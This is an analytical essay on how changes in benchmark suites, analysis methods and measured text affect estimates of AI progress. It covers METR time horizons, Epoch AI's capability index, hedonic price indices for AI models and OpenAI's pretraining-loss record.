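Both versions of GPT-4 have shorter horizons on suite 1.1 than on suite 1, while every later model in the table has a longer one. Over the 29 months from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on suite 1, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on suite 1.1, doubling every 4.9 months.

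### Was it really the tasks?

METR changed the set of models as well as the tasks. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on suite 1, because some were no longer available, some needed different software and others had never been near the frontier. The two trends since 2023 are therefore based on different but overlapping sets of models. The comparison from GPT-4 to GPT-5 avoids this problem, but it depends on only two models.

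METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The choice of software can change a single model's estimate, though some of these differences are noise.

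On the new tasks, the software made little difference to the horizons of the three models that METR tested with both the old and new versions. For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon from 94 to 116 minutes with the old software, and the new software then raised it to 119. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software before the model was withdrawn, so the new software can't explain the 35% fall in that model's horizon. These results support METR's view that the software accounts for only a small part of the changes.

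The intervals for the two doubling times since 2023 overlap, but this is not good evidence that the change of tasks had no effect. Each interval shows how much the result could vary if METR drew a completely new set of tasks, whereas *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in the data for both suites. Two suites with so much in common should give more similar results than two independent ones.

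METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers suite 1.1 an improvement overall, but that doesn't show that 131 days is closer to the true doubling time than 165. There was no defined population of tasks to sample from, so each figure is the doubling time for one selection of tasks.

The long tasks are a particular concern because METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in suite 1, and used estimates for the rest. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Kwa (2026) passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If such an error doubled Claude Opus 4.5's horizon but left GPT-4's unchanged, one of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes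 and Opus 4.5's 320 would be false, and the true doubling time would be 18% longer than measured.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* called faster estimates of progress the most relevant news from the update, contrasting METR's old doubling time of seven months with growth of about tenfold a year. Most of that difference came from looking at a shorter, more recent period. Suite 1 had already shown tenfold yearly growth for models since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days. The change of tasks added to the difference.

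### How much do METR's methods matter?

Even when the tasks stay the same, the horizons depend on how METR analyses the results. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, tried many alternative analyses, which mostly lowered recent models' horizons. He still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

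METR had just corrected a mistake that made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. An error like this changes the trend because it affects some models more than others.

In Barry's note, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine when Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. It fell even though this record is better than the model's real one. The original curve was shallower because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later.

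A few tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

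The same problem affected earlier models. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, because some tasks rank among the longest partly through error. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although Barry stresses that the uncertainty is very large.

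Errors of this size have a much smaller effect on a long trend. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings. Cutting the final figure by 40% removes 0.7 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time by about 11%. The same error would change the doubling time more over a shorter period.

By then, suite 1.1 had few tasks left that could separate the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, a range of 3.6 doublings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

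### Is every doubling the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, using results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of suite 1.1. They fitted a flexible curve, which could rise faster in some places than in others, in place of a straight line. They estimated each task's difficulty from both its length and the models' results.

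The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat and longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The new method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures.

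The flat stretch mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Estimates for the strongest models hardly changed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They also found that METR's published horizons match their own ability estimates almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), and match the new time-horizon estimates less closely. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of progress in ability on these tasks, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

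In a new suite with longer tasks, difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate as in the current range. If 20-hour and 60-hour tasks are about equally hard for models, horizons will rise quickly through that range with little improvement in ability. If 60-hour tasks are far harder, the trend will appear to slow.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) re-examined the human times, allowing for tasks with few successful attempts, tasks that nobody completed and failed attempts. METR leaves out failures because people often gave up for unrelated reasons, but a failed five-hour attempt may also mean that the task takes longer than five hours. Including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

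Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is reassuring about METR's analysis, but all the variations concern the human times, so they don't test the effect of selecting different tasks. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that would not show up in the public data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easy tasks. Recent models' horizons would then be too short as well, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

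The data are also too limited to determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four statistical models to the suite 1.1 results. All four fit the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then it had added the harder tasks on which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

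A doubling time of 110 days looks like a speed-up compared with the 131 days for models since 2023 on suite 1.1, but like a slowdown compared with the 89 days for models since 2024 on the same suite. It is almost the same as the 109 days for models since 2024 on suite 1. These comparisons mix different tasks, models and periods. Isolating the effect of the new tasks would require doubling times for the same models over the same dates on both the old and new tasks.

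### What a quality-adjusted price index needs from a suite

Economists also use benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper. A price index tracks what the same thing costs over time, which is difficult when products improve. If a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with a faster one at the same price, a quality-adjusted price index counts that as a fall in price because the buyer gets more for the money.

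Statistical agencies often use a matched-model index, which tracks each product's price while it is on sale and averages the changes across products. This index never compares an old laptop with a newer one, so it misses the improvement in quality. Analysts can make that comparison with a hedonic index. They use the products on sale to estimate how much buyers pay for extra quality, then calculate how much the price of a given level of quality has changed.

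*The Price of Intelligence* does this for AI models sold to software developers, using ability estimated from benchmark scores to measure quality. It covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Its rates are annual changes in the natural logarithm of price, so a decline of 0.51 is a fall of about 40% (1 − e^−0.51).

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year, or 7%. The hedonic index chosen in advance fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), about seven times as fast. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the hedonic index's whole decline came from the models' growing ability.

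The study's first version itself contained a false change where two data sources were joined. It covered prices up to August 2026 and reported a decline of 0.73 a year. But the August prices came from live web pages and the earlier ones from archived pages, and the two sources listed different products. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. The November version therefore stops in July.

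### Why spacing matters more than order

In the following example, two models are on sale in January and a better one appears in July. The two scales rank the models the same way but space them differently.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale from | January | January | July |
| Price per million tokens | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Ability on scale 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability on scale 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

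On scale 1, B is one unit better than A and costs twice as much, so each unit of ability doubles the price. A model as good as C would have cost $4 in January. Since C costs $2 in July, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 50%.

On scale 2, the same doubling in price buys two units of ability, so each unit raises the price by only 41%. A model as good as C would have cost $2.83 in January, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%. The two scales still rank the models in the same order.

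Something very similar happened when *The Price of Intelligence* dropped its six suspect anchor benchmarks, which left the models' ranking almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998). The six were the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the everyday-reasoning tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a set of school science questions called ARC, and GSM8K. The annual rate of decline in price, in logs, changed much more:

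| Treatment of errors in the ability estimates | All ten anchors | Without the six | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Move uncertain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale in the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model and combine the results | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

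When the study treated the estimates as exact, the average ability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. But a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much with all ten anchors, and only 1.6 times as much without the six. Dropping the six therefore made a similar improvement worth much less in the index.

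The plausible-values method gives a smaller and less certain change because it makes its random draws without using prices, which weakens the estimated link between price and ability. The study can't determine which of the three treatments is correct for its data.

The slower decline also does not prove that the six benchmarks were contaminated, because removing them changed the mix of skills being measured. The four remaining anchors are two sets of mathematics problems, WeirdML and METR's time horizons, so the scale shifted towards mathematics and programming and away from general knowledge and everyday reasoning. Whatever the cause, anyone who checked only the rankings would have concluded that the choice of anchors made no difference.

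### The same problem with processor prices

*The Price of Intelligence* compares its results with those of Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018), who used performance benchmark scores to adjust processor prices for quality in *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* They found that the producer price index, an official US measure that used matched models, understated the decline in prices compared with their hedonic index.

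Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that posted prices for existing chips no longer fell much when better chips came out, so the official index stopped picking up much of the improvement. Suppose a maker sells a chip for $400 and then launches one twice as fast at the same price. If it cuts the old chip to $200, a matched-model index records a 50% fall, even though it never compares the two chips. If the old chip stays at $400 until the maker discontinues it, the index records no change.

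Most of the change in quality-adjusted prices for AI models also came when new models appeared. February and September 2025 together account for half of the total change in the main index. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. The prices of models already on sale barely moved in those months.

The official index did not show the decline in processor prices because of how it compared products. A hedonic index could correct that by using benchmarks of measured speed. For AI, a hedonic index solves the same problem but introduces another, because its measure of quality is an estimate that depends on the choice of tests.

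### How large is the effect of the suite?

The cases use different units, so the simplest comparison is the percentage change in each growth rate. For time horizons, the table uses doublings per year.

| Case | What changed | Original rate | New rate | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, 2019 to 2025 | METR's tasks, except for the oldest models | 1.9 doublings a year | 1.9 | none |
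| Time horizons since 2023 | METR's tasks, some of the models and the software | 2.2 doublings a year | 2.8 | +26% |
| Time horizons since 2024 | the same | 3.4 doublings a year | 4.1 | +23% |
| AI prices, ability estimates treated as exact | six of ten anchors removed | decline of 0.89 a year | 0.38 | −57% |
| AI prices, uncertain estimates adjusted | the same | decline of 0.75 a year | 0.35 | −53% |
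| AI prices, plausible values | the same | decline of 0.51 a year | 0.34 | −33%, but uncertain |

When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* removed benchmarks at random, 95% of the resulting growth rates fell between 22% below and 16% above the original. METR's change of tasks had a somewhat larger effect, and the two better-measured price results changed by more than half. Unlike random removal, both changes altered the mix of tests. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, and the price study removed most of the tests that linked old models to new ones. The price results also reflect ability less directly, so their changes shouldn't be read as errors in the growth of ability itself.

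These changes affect practical conclusions, though none makes rapid progress look like stagnation. Kwa defines a one-month time horizon as 167 working hours. If the trend since 2023 continued from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it would reach that level in about 28 months on suite 1 and 21 months on suite 1.1. A level of ability that costs $100 today would cost $7 in three years at the fastest rate of decline in the table, and $32 if the only difference were the removal of the six anchors.

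## Did AI progress speed up, or did the tests change?

Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its combined scale for dozens of benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. New kinds of test appeared in the same period, so the speed-up could be due to faster progress in the models, the change in tests, or both.

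### How Epoch AI found the break

Epoch AI took index scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record on release. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors. To measure the uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the data at random and refitted the lines.

| | Best fit | 90% interval |
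|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A commenter on the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI compared the two lines using two standard measures that penalise the extra numbers, and the bent line scored better on both. By one of them, the Akaike information criterion, the data supported the bent line 13.5 times as strongly as the straight one. But with only 17 data points, the usual small-sample correction reduces that figure to about 4, which is moderate evidence.

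Epoch AI's table of scores also shows that growth before the bend was uneven. The record score rose from 104 in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, then barely rose over the next year, reaching 126.6 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Part of the measured acceleration therefore comes from the end of a pause in which no released model clearly beat GPT-4. The earliest scores are also very uncertain, although Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

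In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well each predicted the performance of models released after the data used to fit it. The best was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. Their performance jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

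### Could both scales share one distortion?

Even if all these calculations are correct, the apparent acceleration may reflect a change in the tests. Benchmark makers write tests that separate the models of their day, so the tests change as the models do. Many tests from 2024 and 2025 covered mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. The index gives each model a single ability score, so adding these tests gives those skills more weight in the score. A model that has improved mainly at mathematics then looks as if it has improved at everything.

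Tasks with several steps can also exaggerate gains in ability. In the earlier pass/fail example, ability rose by one unit a year, and the chance of completing a ten-step task was 4% in year 2, 28% in year 3 and 62% in year 4. Converted back with the usual response curve, those scores imply yearly gains of 2.1 and 1.4 units. An analyst who used single-step tests for the early years and ten-step tests for the later ones, and assumed the same slope for both, would report that progress sped up by 40% to 110% even though ability rose at a constant rate.

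METR's suite is vulnerable to this error because its tasks range from a few seconds of work to long projects, and METR fits one slope to each model's results across all of them. Epoch AI estimates a slope for each benchmark, which can account for differences between old and new tests if enough models have been run on both. But neither scale has a natural unit of ability that would reveal a mistake.

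### Which replies answer the objection?

Agreement between two methods is the most common evidence offered for a real speed-up, but two scales with the same flaw would also agree. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, uses Epoch AI's index to check whether METR's speed-up comes from its choice of coding tasks. Agreement does make an accident in one data set less likely, and ErnestScribbler's check suggests that noise in METR's human task times isn't a good explanation either. However, METR's and Epoch AI's scales both assume an S-shaped response curve, rely mostly on answers that a computer can check, and needed harder tasks as models improved.

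The two accelerations also agree only loosely. One is 90% and the other 40%, and they start six months apart. October 2024 falls outside Epoch AI's interval for the date of the bend in its index.

One known flaw in METR's scale probably weakens the objection. Horizons could grow easily between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, the leading horizon rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, before METR's break. This easy growth would have made the earlier rate look too fast and the acceleration too small.

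A second reply is that the break coincides with a known change in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary model V3, which allows a small direct comparison. METR estimated horizons of 18 minutes (interval 9 to 34) for V3 and 27 minutes (13 to 51) for R1, which came out a month later. METR tested both models on its own tasks, so a change of tests can't explain the difference, although the intervals overlap widely.

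Epoch AI's interval for the bend ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, so the dates match less closely than people often assume. The method may be responsible for the mismatch, because it forces the two lines to meet and so allows no jump. If scores had jumped by 3 points that September while growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the later line, extended backwards, would cross the earlier one about five months before, in April (3 ÷ 7.2 years). Another commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, may already have benefited from reinforcement learning.

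Even an exact match in dates wouldn't settle the question, because the new tests arrived at about the same time as the new training. Separating the results by company helps more. The blogger nostalgebraist later pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still active, that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but their growth roughly doubled in late 2025.

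Epoch AI's table supports the point about Anthropic. From Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, Anthropic's best score rose at a rate of 11.6 points a year. From then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the rate was 12.5 points a year. Claude 2's score is very uncertain, so the first rate is rough.

The best evidence that the break came from the models is that OpenAI's trend bent at around 130 points, while Anthropic's models passed 130 in mid-2024 and kept improving at about the same rate as before. If new tests had stretched the scale at that level of ability, every company's trend should have bent as its models passed it.

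However, it doesn't rule out the tests' tilt towards reasoning as an explanation. If new tests favour reasoning skills, each company's trend line will steepen when that company starts training heavily for those skills, whether or not its models improve at other work.

Simulations also give the index some support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applied its method to artificial data with a built-in acceleration, and the method could detect it. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but if the artificial scores follow the response curve that the method assumes, the simulation can't show whether real benchmark scores follow it too.

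Results on WeirdML weakly suggest that the acceleration was not general. Epoch AI found that a single straight line best fitted progress on the benchmark, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. But only about a year of results predated the reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a moderate break in the trend.

The evidence makes it likely that leading models started improving faster in 2024 at mathematics, programming and similar tasks. It doesn't establish that they started improving faster at work in general, and the tests' emphasis on mathematics and programming may have exaggerated the speedup.

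### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The dispute resumed in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

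METR measured the acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes benchmarks added by the company. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, as explanations for the lower figure. If the earlier scores were too low, correcting them would change the measured acceleration without any change in recent models.

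Anthropic's choice of benchmarks is unlikely to have created the whole break, because nostalgebraist also finds it in the ordinary index. The shape of the break is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Including unreleased models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fit the data well.

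Forecasts depend on whether the recent gains reflect only faster growth or also a one-off jump. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A one-off jump of 4 points followed by growth of 25 points a year would give the same total after one year, but in the second year the models would gain 25 points instead of 29.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published index results support a range of possible accelerations, and readers must rely on METR's account of how the redacted evidence affected its judgement.

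News reports also broadened the finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes the same distinction and says it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

### A measure without test questions

Researchers can avoid changing tests by measuring how well each model predicts the same fixed text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

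Measuring perplexity requires no questions, marking or pass mark, and the score doesn't hit a ceiling when models master a set of tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a common measure for AI companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record in support.

OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

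OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a bent line to it, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

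Epoch AI's benchmark index sped up in 2024, but loss did not start falling faster until 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is 26 points ahead of GPT-4 in Epoch AI's table. Techkoll reports that when loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR sped up to match.

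Reinforcement learning explains much of the first mismatch. OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before that stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. We can't use loss to check whether the 2024 acceleration was real, because it is measured before the training that probably caused the speedup.

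METR researchers suggest that the second mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Benchmark scores depend on that skill but loss does not, so one can change without the other. Techkoll points out that this hypothesis comes from a lightly reviewed research note.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued against relying on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss, according to Techkoll's account of his argument, and GPT-4o and o3 fit that pattern. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a limit based on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of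 reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better training methods.

None of these objections shows that OpenAI's recent fall in loss wasn't real. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training and then applied two years of research at once. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.05 a year, which is a third of the recent rate. If gw is right, that average may be a better guide to the next few years than the recent rate.

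### The choice of text

A fixed text works like a small benchmark suite in which each kind of writing is weighted by its share of the text. Suppose a company's models reduce their loss by 0.15 a year on code and by 0.03 on ordinary prose. The same models would show a yearly fall of 0.15 on a text made entirely of code, 0.09 on an even mixture, and 0.042 on a text with 10% code.

OpenAI's text is code from one company, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Companies have worked especially hard on programming, so progress there may exceed progress on other kinds of writing. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, according to Techkoll, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR warns that the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because they use different texts. Anthropic's change may also look less clear partly because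 its loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The unit of measurement can change even when the text stays the same. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI's record may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. That false rise would cancel more than two years of progress at the rate before 2026 and make the later acceleration look too large. Measuring loss per character instead of per token avoids the problem.

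### What would settle the question?

The clearest test would be to run old and new models on one suite whose contents, marking and method of analysis researchers had fixed in advance. It would need tasks easy enough for models from 2023 and hard enough for models from 2026, with no large gaps in difficulty between them. It would also need work outside mathematics and programming, including some that people have to judge. Each explanation for the 2024 break predicts a different result:

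| Explanation | Mathematics and programming | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Progress sped up in general | growth increases | growth increases |
| Progress sped up mainly in reasoning | growth increases | growth changes little |
| Only the tests changed | growth stays steady | growth stays steady |

Researchers should test models from several companies, because the companies adopted the new training at different times. If the models caused the break, the trend in each company's results on the same tests should change when its training changed. Researchers should also use the same software and computing limits for every model, or report separately how much the newer models gain from extra computing.

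The equivalent test for the 2026 fall in loss would use several fixed texts, such as code from different companies, scientific papers and fiction, all written after the newest model's training cutoff. If loss fell faster on all of them, OpenAI's choice of text would not explain its result. If it fell faster only on code, the acceleration would be real but limited to code.

Both tests require access to old models, and OpenAI has withdrawn the first version of GPT-4, which set the record just before the year-long pause in Epoch AI's data.
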